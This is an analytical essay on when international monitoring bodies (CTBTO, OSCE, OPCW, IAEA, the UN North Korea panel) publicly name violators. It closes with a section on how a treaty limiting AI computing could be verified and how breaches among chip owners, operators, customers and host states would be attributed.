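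Even then, the inspectors would report only facts, including any that might help to identify a violator, and the Council would consider whether a breach had occurred. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, the Council's decisions on matters of substance need the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or 34, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. This threshold is harder to meet than the IAEA Board's.

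Each member must prevent nuclear explosions anywhere under its control, so the location of an explosion would usually identify the responsible state, as the location of a violation did under the 1949 armistice agreements. Location would not identify the state responsible for an explosion over the open ocean.

### North Korea, 3 September 2017

At 03:30 UTC on 3 September 2017, 36 seismic stations registered a strong shock in north-eastern North Korea. Member states received the data immediately and the first automatic analysis about an hour later. In a CTBTO statement (2017), Lassina Zerbo, the organisation's executive secretary, called the shock an "unusual seismic event" in the area of the country's nuclear test site. "If confirmed as a nuclear test", he said, it would be another breach of the norm against testing. He also urged North Korea to refrain from further tests. He would not guess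 when reporters asked whether it had been a hydrogen bomb, according to Reuters' *CTBTO says North Korea nuclear test 'much larger' than previous events* (2017).

Two days later the analysts issued their reviewed bulletin, using data from 131 seismic stations. According to CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017), they raised the magnitude of the North Korean event from 5.8 to 6.1 and narrowed its location to 109 square kilometres, about a tenth of the area an inspection team may search. They described the event as "consistent with a man-made explosion". They added that it could be classified as nuclear only once a station detected radioactivity from it, and that the classification was up to member states.

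The organisation was much more willing to say that an event was not an explosion. A second, smaller shock had followed eight and a half minutes after the first, and the analysts said outright that it was not an explosion. They later found it consistent with a collapsing cavity. When two more tremors occurred on 23 September, Zerbo wrote on Twitter the same day that they were "unlikely Man-made", as Fortune (2017) reported. The organisation can rule out an explosion without accusing anyone, and doing so may prevent a false alarm.

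Others called the event a nuclear test. North Korea was the first, announcing a successful explosion within hours. In *Statement by the Chairperson of the Preparatory Commission*, Franceschi Navarro (2017) wrote that the signals were "likely caused by a nuclear test", though she too added "if proven". She was Panama's ambassador and chaired the member states' meetings, and was not a member of staff. On 4 September the UN's political chief, Jeffrey Feltman, opened his briefing to the UN Security Council with North Korea's own announcement. A week later the Council unanimously condemned "the nuclear test conducted by the DPRK" and tightened sanctions.

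The Council did not wait for radioactive traces of the test, and none were ever found. By April 2018 the organisation thought there was very little chance of still detecting any. Without them, nobody could classify the explosion as nuclear by the organisation's own criterion. The case was still easy, because North Korea boasted about the test and the organisation in practice accepted its word. In 2026 the organisation's head counted it among six tests "conducted and declared" by that country.

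### The allegation about 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 (Conference on Disarmament, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). He said that China had used decoupling, setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves. He also said that China had been preparing for tests of "hundreds of tons" of TNT equivalent, but he gave no size for the 2020 test. According to Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026), the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory.

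Zerbo's successor, Robert Floyd, replied the same day in a statement from the CTBTO (2026). He said the network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. He added that on the day in question its stations had picked up no event matching "the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that later analysis had not changed this finding.

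On 11 February China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's finding as full proof that the American claim was groundless, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). He left out the 500-tonne limit in that account. The lack of an identified test proves very little about tests too small for the network to identify. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, an American think tank's study of China's old test site, also cited Floyd's first statement to support its finding that no seismic event had occurred there. Its satellite images were inconclusive.

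On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that the test had occurred at 09:18 UTC and had a magnitude of about 2.75. In a second statement that day, Floyd said the network had recorded "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at that time (CTBTO, 2026). He said both were far below the 500-tonne level, and that "with this data alone, it is not possible to assess the cause".

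The two statements are compatible, because the network had recorded something, but nothing its analysts could identify as a nuclear explosion. Floyd may have looked at the data for that minute only after Yeaw named it. But most readers of the first statement would have concluded that the instruments had recorded nothing, and for eleven days China could cite it as evidence of that.

The United States then used data from the same network. Yeaw told the Geneva conference that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a "probable explosion" and that the signals did not look like mining, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. He also said China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to its test site as those the United States accepts near its own. According to a transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), a spokeswoman who was asked on 25 February about the two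 small events did not mention them in her reply and repeated that the accusation was groundless.

### How good is the evidence?

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, gave the most useful outside opinion. It found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at 09:18, with strong compressional waves compared to shear waves. Explosions tend to produce this pattern because they push outwards in every direction, whereas rock slips sideways in an earthquake. But an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation, and its seismologist told NPR that the event could still have been natural (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

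The positions Floyd published lie almost 60 kilometres apart, which is also a problem for the American account of a single explosion. The distance may mean little, since the locations of such weak signals are very uncertain.

Decoupling, or setting off an explosion in an underground cavity, makes it harder to rule out a test. Liang cites a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that a cavity in rock like that at Lop Nur could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 400-tonne explosion would then look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. The network can sometimes detect such small explosions near old test sites, because analysts can compare new signals with records of past tests, but proving what caused a signal is harder than detecting it.

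Washington probably has evidence beyond seismic data, because DiNanno said that the Chinese military had hidden the tests knowing they broke its commitments, and seismometers can't detect motives. PISM, the Polish institute, thinks that American agencies had high confidence in their sources, but notes that no other government had confirmed the claim. The published evidence fits a small explosion and a small earthquake about equally well, so outsiders must decide how much to trust American intelligence. China argues that Washington wants a pretext to resume its own testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, but that is not evidence of what happened in 2020.

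Since then the United States and China have dealt with the matter largely between themselves. In September 2026 Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that they had been quietly discussing China's arsenal amid American doubts about its compliance. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that on 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield tests. The experiment imitated a decoupled test, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026).

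### Checking without deciding

Leaving the verdict to states seems to protect the staff. In February 2026 American and Chinese officials accused each other of bad faith, yet both cited the organisation's data and neither accused it of bias. Iran, by contrast, has accused the IAEA of bias. The CTBTO also needs the goodwill of host governments, because one that felt wronged could stop sending data from its stations.

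Equal access to the data also let Norwegian scientists examine the American claim without asking Washington's permission. Outsiders had no such access to the IAEA's measurements in Iran. However, few countries have an institute like NORSAR. The others can ask the data centre for help, but its own experts could not determine the cause of the signals recorded on 22 June 2020. A government without seismologists or spy satellites would probably follow its allies or say nothing.

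The larger weakness is that nobody has to reach a conclusion. The Security Council reached one about North Korea in eight days, but it could not do so about the US accusation against China because both countries have a veto. The treaty is not in force, partly because neither country has ratified it. If it were, the United States could have requested an inspection at Lop Nur, and China would have had 72 hours to explain itself. If the treaty's Executive Council had approved the request, China would have had to let the inspectors in.

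## When monitors name violators: the cases compared

The CTBTO leaves every verdict to governments, while the armistice commissions of the 1950s condemned governments dozens of times a year. The other bodies fall in between. Some organisations have more than one row in the table because they behaved differently under different mandates. The six explanations do not draw on the case of the UN panel on North Korea, in the last row, so it can serve as a test of them.

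| Body | Mandate | Evidence | Needed the accused for access? | Who decided, and how | What it named | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCE in Ukraine, 2014–22 | Establish and report facts | Craters, sounds, drone images | Yes, daily | Staff and the OSCE's Chair; 57 states renewed by consensus | Directions of fire; at Mariupol, who held the firing area | Renewals until 2022, when Russia opposed one |
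| OSCE in Kosovo, 1998–99 | Report non-compliance by "any side" | Monitors watched the attack and found bodies | Yes, but under threat of NATO air strikes | Head of mission, alone | Yugoslav security forces | Belgrade ordered him out, then relented |
| Armistice commissions, 1949–56 | Decide complaints | Visits to the scene, witnesses | Seldom; the victim let them in | Both parties and a UN chairman, by majority | Israel, Jordan or Egypt | Boycotts; Israel ended investigations on its side in 1956 |
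| UN force in Lebanon, since 2006 | Monitor Resolution 1701 | What patrols see | Yes | Staff; Security Council renews, with veto | Israel often, armed groups rarely | Mandate ends on 31 December 2026 |
| UN observers in Georgia, 2008 | Investigate ceasefire violations | Drone video, radar | Partly | Staff; Security Council renews, with veto | Russian air force | Two renewals, then a Russian veto in 2009 |
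| OPCW Fact-Finding Mission, from 2014 | Establish whether chemicals were used | Samples, witnesses | Partly | Staff | The chemical | Later teams used its samples |
| OPCW-UN joint mechanism, 2015–17 | Identify perpetrators | Samples, witnesses, munitions | Little | Staff; Security Council renews, with veto | Syria four times, Islamic State twice | Three Russian vetoes |
| OPCW team on Syria, since 2019 | Identify perpetrators | Stockpile chemistry, fragments, flight data | No | Staff; member states vote, without veto | Syrian air force, Islamic State | Syria lost its vote from 2021 to 2026 |
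| IAEA in Iran | Report non-compliance | Samples, cameras, states' intelligence | Yes | Board of 35, by majority, without veto | Iran's non-compliance | Iran cut access; referral in 2026 |
| IAEA at Zaporizhzhia, since 2022 | Report attacks on the plant | Staff on site, little forensic work | Yes, from both armies | Director General | No attacker | The team is still there |
| CTBTO | Supply data; states judge | Seismic and other sensors | Partly; hosts own the stations | Nobody; each state for itself | A "man-made explosion" in 2017 | UN sanctions in 2017; nothing over the 2020 allegation |
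| UN panel on North Korea, 2009–24 | Assess how states apply sanctions | States' information, photographs, press | No | Eight experts; Security Council renews, with veto | North Korea and those who helped it | Russian veto in 2024 |

These cases were selected to include both outcomes, and all are well documented and politically contested, so they can't show how often monitors stay silent in general. In more than half of the rows, Russia was the accused, an ally of the accused or the state with the blocking vote, so a pattern across the cases may partly be a pattern about Russia. The cases can still provide counter-examples, and one good counter-example is enough to show that an explanation is incomplete.

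### Mandate and evidence

Of the explanations compared, a body's mandate best predicts whether it will name a violator. Every body in the table with an explicit instruction to identify perpetrators, or to say which side had broken the rules, did so at least once. The OPCW's two investigations of Ltamenah come closest to an experiment. Its members changed the instruction between them, and only the second team named a perpetrator, though it also had more time and better evidence.

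But monitors don't need an explicit instruction to name violators. The observers in Georgia named the Russian air force under a mandate to investigate violations and try to resolve them. The OSCE's monitors said more at Mariupol than they had at Volnovakha eleven days earlier, though their mandate hadn't changed.

When 82 governments voted in June 2018 to have the OPCW identify perpetrators in Syria, most of them had presumably already decided who the main perpetrator was. An attribution mandate may largely be a sign that enough governments want a violator named. If so, putting the same words into another treaty would achieve less than the OPCW example suggests. The IAEA's Statute requires its Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board still took fifteen months to do so in the latest Iranian case.

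Weak evidence explains many of the silences, including those over the drones at Zaporizhzhia, the signals from Lop Nur in 2020 and most of the explosions that OSCE patrols heard at night. It doesn't explain all of them. The OSCE admitted that responsibility was sometimes clear, and its monitors still did not name violators after they acquired long-range drones. The Fact-Finding Mission did not name the attacker even when it had witnesses to an air raid on a town whose defenders had no aircraft.

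Weak evidence does not always prevent an accusation either. One armistice commission chairman said that nobody could tell who had fired first, then voted for an Israeli text on that question.

### Access, mediation and votes

If monitors keep quiet to protect their access, those who depend on it most should be the most careful about naming violators. The OSCE in Ukraine and the IAEA team at Zaporizhzhia fit this pattern. The OPCW's Syria team also fits, because it named violators when Damascus had already shut it out and it had no access to lose. Kosovo does not fit, because unarmed verifiers there accused the police they lived among. NATO's threat of air strikes protected those verifiers, but the UN force in Lebanon regularly names Israel without such protection.

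Monitors sometimes lose access when they name a violator, as the IAEA did in Iran. But the missions in Kosovo and Georgia kept working after they had accused a government, so the risk depends on what else the accused government would lose by cutting off access.

The argument that monitors avoid naming violators so that they can mediate fits the cases less well. It fits Ukraine, where the head of the monitoring mission also co-ordinated talks on security, and the IAEA, which arranged local truces for power-line repairs. But the CTBTO names nobody even though it doesn't mediate, and the observers in Georgia named Russia while trying to settle disputes on the ground. The IAEA's Board also held back its first finding on Iran for almost two years while three European governments did the negotiating, which should have left it freer to speak.

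Votes matter most for what happens after a body names a violator. No body in the table lost its mandate for naming a government that had neither a veto nor an ally with one. The joint mechanism on Syria lost its mandate after naming the Syrian government, an ally of Russia. The OPCW's later team reached similar conclusions about the same government and survived, because other members could outvote Syria and Russia. In the Kosovo case, the accused state had no vote in the OSCE.

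The vote is a less reliable explanation of silence itself. The observers in Georgia accused a permanent member of the Security Council, and the joint mechanism must have known in 2017 what Russia was likely to do. Monitors with a clear instruction seem to name violators anyway.

The remaining explanation is the fear that publicity spreads violations. None of the bodies in the table has given this as its reason for silence. The idea comes from academic work on how governments handle such information, where the argument is more careful than this summary suggests.

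### Can publicity make compliance worse?

The usual view is that exposing violations strengthens rules, because it gets violators punished and reassures everyone else that they will hear about cheating. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson agree that this is often true but describe two ways it can fail.

Carnegie and Carson call the first the pessimism mechanism. States follow a rule partly because they think that most others do and that a violator would be shunned. A state that learns of many violations will conclude that the rule matters less to others than it had thought, and that breaking it would do less harm to its reputation. Carnegie and Carson take the idea from sociologists, who noticed that ignorance of how often people break a norm can help sustain it.

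The second is the threat mechanism. News of a neighbour's secret weapons programme, for example, may frighten a state into starting its own. The mechanism requires a violation that endangers the state hearing about it, so it matters more for arms control and ceasefires than for human rights.

They then build a formal model with three states. A may break the rule, B may follow its example, and E is an enforcer with better information than B. The game runs in this order:

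1. Chance determines whether A would gain a lot or a little by breaking the rule.
2. A breaks the rule or keeps it. E can see which, but B cannot.
3. If A has broken it, chance determines whether E can punish A severely or only mildly.
4. E publishes the violation or hides it. Hiding has a small cost.
5. If E publishes, A either gives up the violation and escapes punishment, or continues and is punished.
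6. B decides whether to break the rule as well, knowing only what E has published.

The monitor (E) wants as many states as possible to comply. If exposure would make the violator (A) stop, E publishes, because the other state (B) then sees A back down and has no reason to copy it. E also publishes if B would comply whatever it learned, because E would lose something by hiding the violation and gain nothing. E hides the violation only when exposure would not stop A and would lead B, which would otherwise comply, to break the rule.

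A simplified example, with invented numbers and fewer moves than the real model, shows the trade-off. Suppose a violation does 10 units of harm. If E stays silent, the violation continues and the harm is 10. If E names the violator, the violation ends with probability q and the harm is zero. If it doesn't end, half the time a second state commits a violation that also does 10 units of harm, so the average harm is 15. The average harm from naming is therefore 15 × (1 − q), which is less than 10 when q is greater than one third. That threshold would fall to zero if a failed accusation never led to a second violation, and rise to one half if it always did.

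### The evidence from American nuclear secrets

Carnegie and Carson tested the model on 13 cases, from 1967 onwards, in which the United States had private information about another state's nuclear weapons work. They used declassified documents to judge whether American officials thought the state would back down and whether they feared that others would follow it. The United States concealed what it knew about Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990. In all five cases, officials doubted that the state would back down and feared that others would follow. The United States shared what it knew in the other eight cases, which included South Korea, Taiwan, Libya and Brazil.

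Israel is their main example of concealment. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and could not be made to give it up. They worried that Egypt or Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection, and that more distant countries would decide against joining the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". President Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed that year to keep the arsenal secret. The story reached the *New York Times* in 1970, but officials thought an unconfirmed report would do less damage than an admission.

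Washington had a great deal of leverage over South Korea. It threatened to withhold loans and military aid, spoke to potential suppliers and leaked to the press. Seoul suspended its formal weapons programme in 1976.

All 13 cases are consistent with the model, though Carnegie and Carson accept that Pakistan's has more than one sufficient explanation. They point out that India and Iraq were not allies, which counts against the obvious alternative explanation that Washington was protecting its friends. However, the United States leaned towards Iraq for much of its war with Iran in the 1980s. The documents on Israel are better evidence than the overall count, because in them officials give the feared reaction of other states as their reason.

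Two of their definitions limit what the results can show about monitoring bodies. "Publicity" includes telling other governments in private, so some of the eight states were exposed only to a small circle or through leaks. "Violation" includes weapons work by states that had never signed the treaty, such as Israel, India and Pakistan, so a treaty body could not have found them in breach.

### Does the argument apply to international staff?

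Carnegie and Carson deliberately make the enforcer a state. They write that international organisations often have no private information to withhold, whereas a state with good intelligence can choose what to release. Staff also can't punish, as the enforcer (E) does at the fifth step of their model.

Fear of spreading violations does not easily explain the OSCE's practice in Ukraine. The mission published its totals, including a figure of 400,000 violations in a year, but did not name the violators. If it had worried about causing pessimism, it would have withheld those discouraging totals first. Nor could it have been trying to keep either army from learning who was responsible, because soldiers under fire generally knew who was shooting at them. Secrecy elsewhere, such as the confidential annex naming Syrian suspects, follows from confidentiality rules.

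The theory better fits the governments that supply the information. An intelligence service, for example, decides whether the IAEA hears about a warehouse in Tehran. The theory may also fit senior officials who can choose how plainly to write.

Carnegie and Carson also give a reason for international monitors to disclose violations. If states know that the enforcer sometimes hides violations, they may suspect hidden ones everywhere and arm against dangers that don't exist. An organisation with little discretion over what it reports can reassure them, but it will sometimes expose a violation that nobody can reverse. The CTBTO has gone furthest in limiting discretion, because all its members receive the same data and its staff could hardly conceal an event.

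The model also allows B only to keep the rule or break it, but the Iranian case suggests that a frightened neighbour could attack. Even when an attack is already planned, as Israel's was in June 2025, a monitoring body has to consider that the attacker may use the body's words as a justification.

### How accused governments answer

A finding starts an argument, and the accused government usually speaks next. Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, sort the replies into three types, all of which appear in the cases above:

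- A denial disputes the facts. Belgrade said that the dead at Račak were fighters, and the Assad government called the report on Saraqib "fabricated".
- A validity challenge attacks the rule or the institution behind it. Russia argued that the OPCW's members had no power to order the identification of perpetrators.
- An applicability challenge accepts the rule but pleads special circumstances. Iran says that monitoring cannot resume while the United States is threatening to attack.

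They tested these replies on about 2,800 Americans in September 2024. Participants read about an unnamed country accused of invading a neighbour or of imprisoning its opponents. The country either declined to comment or gave one of the three replies, and some participants then read a rebuttal from a UN expert body. In the invasion story, the denial blamed separatists in the neighbouring country, which is close to what Russia said about eastern Ukraine.

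Denials made people less sure that the government was guilty and less willing to punish it. Pleading special circumstances reduced support for punishment even more. It left people just as sure of the facts but less outraged by them. Attacks on the rule itself had no clear effect on support for punishment. The UN's rebuttal cancelled all of the effect of a denial but only part of the effect of a plea of special circumstances.

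Morse and Pratt then repeated the test with 285 officials, mostly from foreign and defence ministries, and found much the same pattern. The sample is weak because only about 2 per cent of the people they contacted took part, and more than half of the participants were American.

The result on denials is encouraging for monitoring bodies, because their staff are best at establishing facts. But the UN message that effectively countered the denial stated that the accused government had carried out the invasion. No participant read a report like the OSCE's from Volnovakha, which gave the direction of fire but did not name who was responsible, so the experiment can't show whether facts without attribution would have worked as well.

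Other studies examine replies outside these three types. In survey experiments, Levin, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, and a co-author found that accusing the critic of faults of its own reduced Americans' support for punitive action, especially when those faults were recent and similar to the ones being criticized. American counter-arguments often failed to restore that support. An earlier working paper, *Strategies of Contestation*, examined how leaders defend themselves to their own citizens over torture, trade and chemical weapons, and found that they could sometimes benefit politically from an accusation.

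Who makes the accusation also matters. Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey, countries that are not firmly in either the Western or the Russian camp. Some participants read that the International Criminal Court had accused Russia of war crimes in Ukraine, and others read the same accusation from the United States. The American accusation left people less convinced of Russia's guilt and less willing to support sanctions. The court's accusation generally moved opinion in the intended direction, though often by too little to be statistically significant.

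Making the accusation also raised trust in the court but lowered trust in the United States. If this holds beyond one court and one war, an international body can persuade people whom a powerful government cannot, so governments have a reason to want that body to name violators.

### A test case: the panel on North Korea

The Security Council created a panel of experts in 2009 to assess how states were applying its sanctions on North Korea. The Secretary-General appointed its eight members, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The panel named violators and evaders in its reports. It had no staff in North Korea for Pyongyang to expel, and it did not mediate. The cases compared so far suggest that such a panel would speak freely and be vulnerable only in the Security Council.

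For about 14 years, the Council's members, including Russia and China, unanimously renewed the panel reporting on North Korea. On 28 March 2024, three weeks after the panel's last report, Russia vetoed the renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained.

The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* reports both sides' explanations of Russia's veto. Russia's representative said the panel had become "a weapon" for the West and was analysing newspaper headlines and poor-quality photographs. The American representative said the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations over the past year. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. Several members said Russia was by then buying North Korean munitions for its war in Ukraine.

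The United States is an interested party, but its explanation fits the timing. The panel used much the same methods in the years when Russia voted for it, and the largest change was in who stood to lose from its reports. Russia also wanted the sanctions themselves to expire after a year unless the Council renewed them. Security Council Report (2024) records that the members had postponed the vote for six days to keep negotiating. Russia vetoed the draft even though it would have kept the panel's midterm report confidential, which suggests that publicity was not its only objection.

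In October 2024 eleven governments set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The members are the United States, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. No outsider can veto the team's work. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, and its second, in October 2025, covered cyber operations and IT workers.

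The third and latest report, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, came out on 16 September 2026. Since the end of 2019 no country has been allowed to host North Koreans who earn money there. The team estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 still work abroad in at least 17 countries and earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. It places 20,000 to 70,000 of them in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, where it says some build military drones and many hold student visas as cover.

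These ranges are very wide, and the upper figure deserves little confidence despite its apparent precision. The team relies on information from the eleven governments and open sources, and acknowledges that it can't independently verify every media report it uses. Its procedure is more impressive. Before publishing, it privately notified 35 countries that it had found North Korean workers on their territory, and it printed replies that contained new information. It also offers to publicise the efforts of countries that investigate or send workers home. Notifying countries first is an easy way to answer one objection to naming, because the accused can correct an error in the findings or put things right before publication.

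The team's weakness is its membership. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that some Council members do not think it has the authority of a body that the Council itself created. The eleven governments seem to agree in part, since they asked the Council to bring back the old panel in a statement reprinted in Mr. Sanctions' *September 16, 2026* (2026). The Council is unlikely to do so while it is so divided. By August it had not even agreed on this year's chairman for its North Korea sanctions committee.

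North Korea has mostly attacked the team itself. It called the team a "ghost group" backed by Washington (Hou 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). It had earlier described the team's work as "illegal" and unconnected with the UN (The Standard, *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity KCNA says*). These are validity challenges, the type that had the least effect in Morse and Pratt's experiment. But Morse and Pratt tested attacks on a rule and a rebuttal from the UN, whereas the accusers here are in fact a group of like-minded governments. Chaudoin and Lim's results suggest that such a group may find it hard to convince people in India or South Africa.

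Governments that were already convinced have acted on the reports. In October 2026 the United States, Australia and the European Union imposed new sanctions over North Korea's overseas workers, its cyber operations and its cooperation with Russia. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (DPRK) Sanctions* (2026) says these measures build on the team's reporting. North Korea's foreign ministry replied that sanctions would not work, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). China and Russia, where nearly all of these workers are, do not participate in the team and are not bound by its findings.

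## Verifying limits on AI computing: who would declare a breach

Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel on North Korea after the panel began reporting on Russia's own conduct. An agreement to limit AI would face the same problem from its first day. The United States and China lead in AI, so inspectors would spend most of their time on those two countries, both of which can veto Security Council resolutions. As of early December 2026, no international body verifies limits on AI, and the plans for one come mainly from researchers and campaigners. They have worked out in some detail how to detect a breach, but in much less detail who would declare it.

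Most of the plans focus on compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to create, or train, AI models and to run them. The most capable models have tended to need the most computing to train. Inspectors can count chips, but not the other main inputs, data and algorithms.

### What inspectors would check

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier technical report sets out what governments would have to verify.

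Inspectors would want to know where the chips are. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Chips could also report their rough location by exchanging signals with several servers, since the delay in each reply depends partly on distance.

Inspectors would also want to know whether anyone is using the chips for prohibited training. Counting the chips would not show this, because most chips that run a finished model can also train a new one. Operators could keep logs, and inspectors could re-run a sample of the logged work on hardware they trust and compare the results. Instruments outside the chips could also help by measuring power use and network traffic, which follow distinctive patterns during large-scale training.

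An agreement might also require tests of finished models for dangerous abilities. The other side would need proof that the developer had submitted the real model, which specialised hardware could provide. MIRI warns that the tests lag behind what the models can do.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. One scheme would need new monitoring hardware in data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides had inspected and could use for checks without exposing each other's secrets. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system that existing data centres could adopt quickly. Taps would record network traffic, and each side would re-run the operator's declared work on machines it trusted.

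*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the technical measures in eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a register of chip locations, and six include short-notice inspections of suspected sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control declared sites and newly made chips with high confidence. Undeclared sites are harder to find, and will become harder still if developers need less computing to build a dangerous model. The paper does not cover the institution that would enforce the rules, settle disputes and punish violations.

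### What governments have agreed

In 2023, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he supported an AI organisation similar to the IAEA. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) cites his support and proposes text for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

Washington and Beijing have agreed on much less than that. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and said the dialogue would next meet by November. It also announced a channel for AI incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications,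 according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. They are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Neither government has explained how the military pledge will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. None of these announcements, as reported, includes a limit on computing or any inspections.

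*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026) discusses how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that another country can test. It concludes that the available methods vary in maturity, and that arrangements acceptable to both the United States and China will need more research and trials.

### One alarm, four suspects

Suppose a company in one country owns the chips in a data centre in a second country, a local firm runs the building, and a customer in a third country rents the chips over the internet. Governments already worry about such arrangements. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne.

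If instruments at a site record a pattern that looks like a prohibited training run, the alarm gives a place and a time, but at least four parties might have broken a rule, each in a different way.

| Party | What it controls | How it might be at fault | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | The hardware | It failed to declare the chips, or moved them without notice | Purchase and transfer records |
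| Data-centre operator | The building, the network and the logs | It gave a false account of what the chips were doing | Logs, compared with re-run work |
| Customer | The job that the chips run | It started a run above the limit | Account records, computer code, interviews with staff |
| Host state | The law and inspectors' access | It permitted the run, or kept it from the inspectors | Official records, its dealings with inspectors |

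The monitors would be in roughly the same position as the OSCE's patrols at Volnovakha, which had a crater and the direction of fire. The evidence identifying the culprit would be in company files in up to three countries, and the monitors could not get it from the instruments at the site.

Public information does not fill the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. In a separate search limited to large sites, Epoch AI found the data centres for only about 15 per cent of the chips. An outsider can therefore often learn who owns chips without learning where they are. Only two of the eight proposals would require companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are, although the customers decide what the chips run.

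A treaty can avoid part of the problem by making states answer for what happens on their territory. The most detailed text so far is MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft bars a state from exceeding the limits on training or permitting anyone within its jurisdiction to do so, and a similar rule covers banned research. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. They intend each of the three states to be responsible for stopping its own part.

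A rule that held states responsible for computing on their territory would, like the 1949 armistice agreements, let monitors report a breach by the host state without identifying the customer. But the host might know less about the run than anyone else involved. If the customer came from the United States or China, accusing a smaller host country would be accurate under the treaty but would miss the government that mattered.

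Inspectors could identify some breaches without investigating how anyone had used the chips. Under the draft, a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, may operate only in a declared facility. If inspectors found one anywhere else, its presence would be a breach, much as the presence of undeclared uranium is for the IAEA.

### How many alarms would be real

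When real breaches are rare, most of the alarms from even a good test are false. The following numbers are invented, since nobody has yet run inspections of AI computing between rival states.

Suppose that inspectors make 1,000 routine inspections and that five of the sites are in breach. Their test detects 90 per cent of real breaches and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent sites. On average it will flag 4.5 of the five guilty sites and about ten of the 995 innocent ones, so only 31 per cent of its alarms will be real. In general, if *b* is the share of sites in breach, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

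*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose the inspectors then apply a second, independent test to every flagged site. It also detects 90 per cent of breaches but has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

| Stage | Sites in breach | Innocent sites | Share in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites inspected | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
| Flagged by the first test | 4.5 | 9.95 | 31% |
| Flagged by both tests | 4.05 | 0.5 | 89% |

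The second test is less accurate than the first, but it still removes most of the false alarms. Requiring both tests would also make inspectors miss more breaches, almost one in five instead of one in ten.

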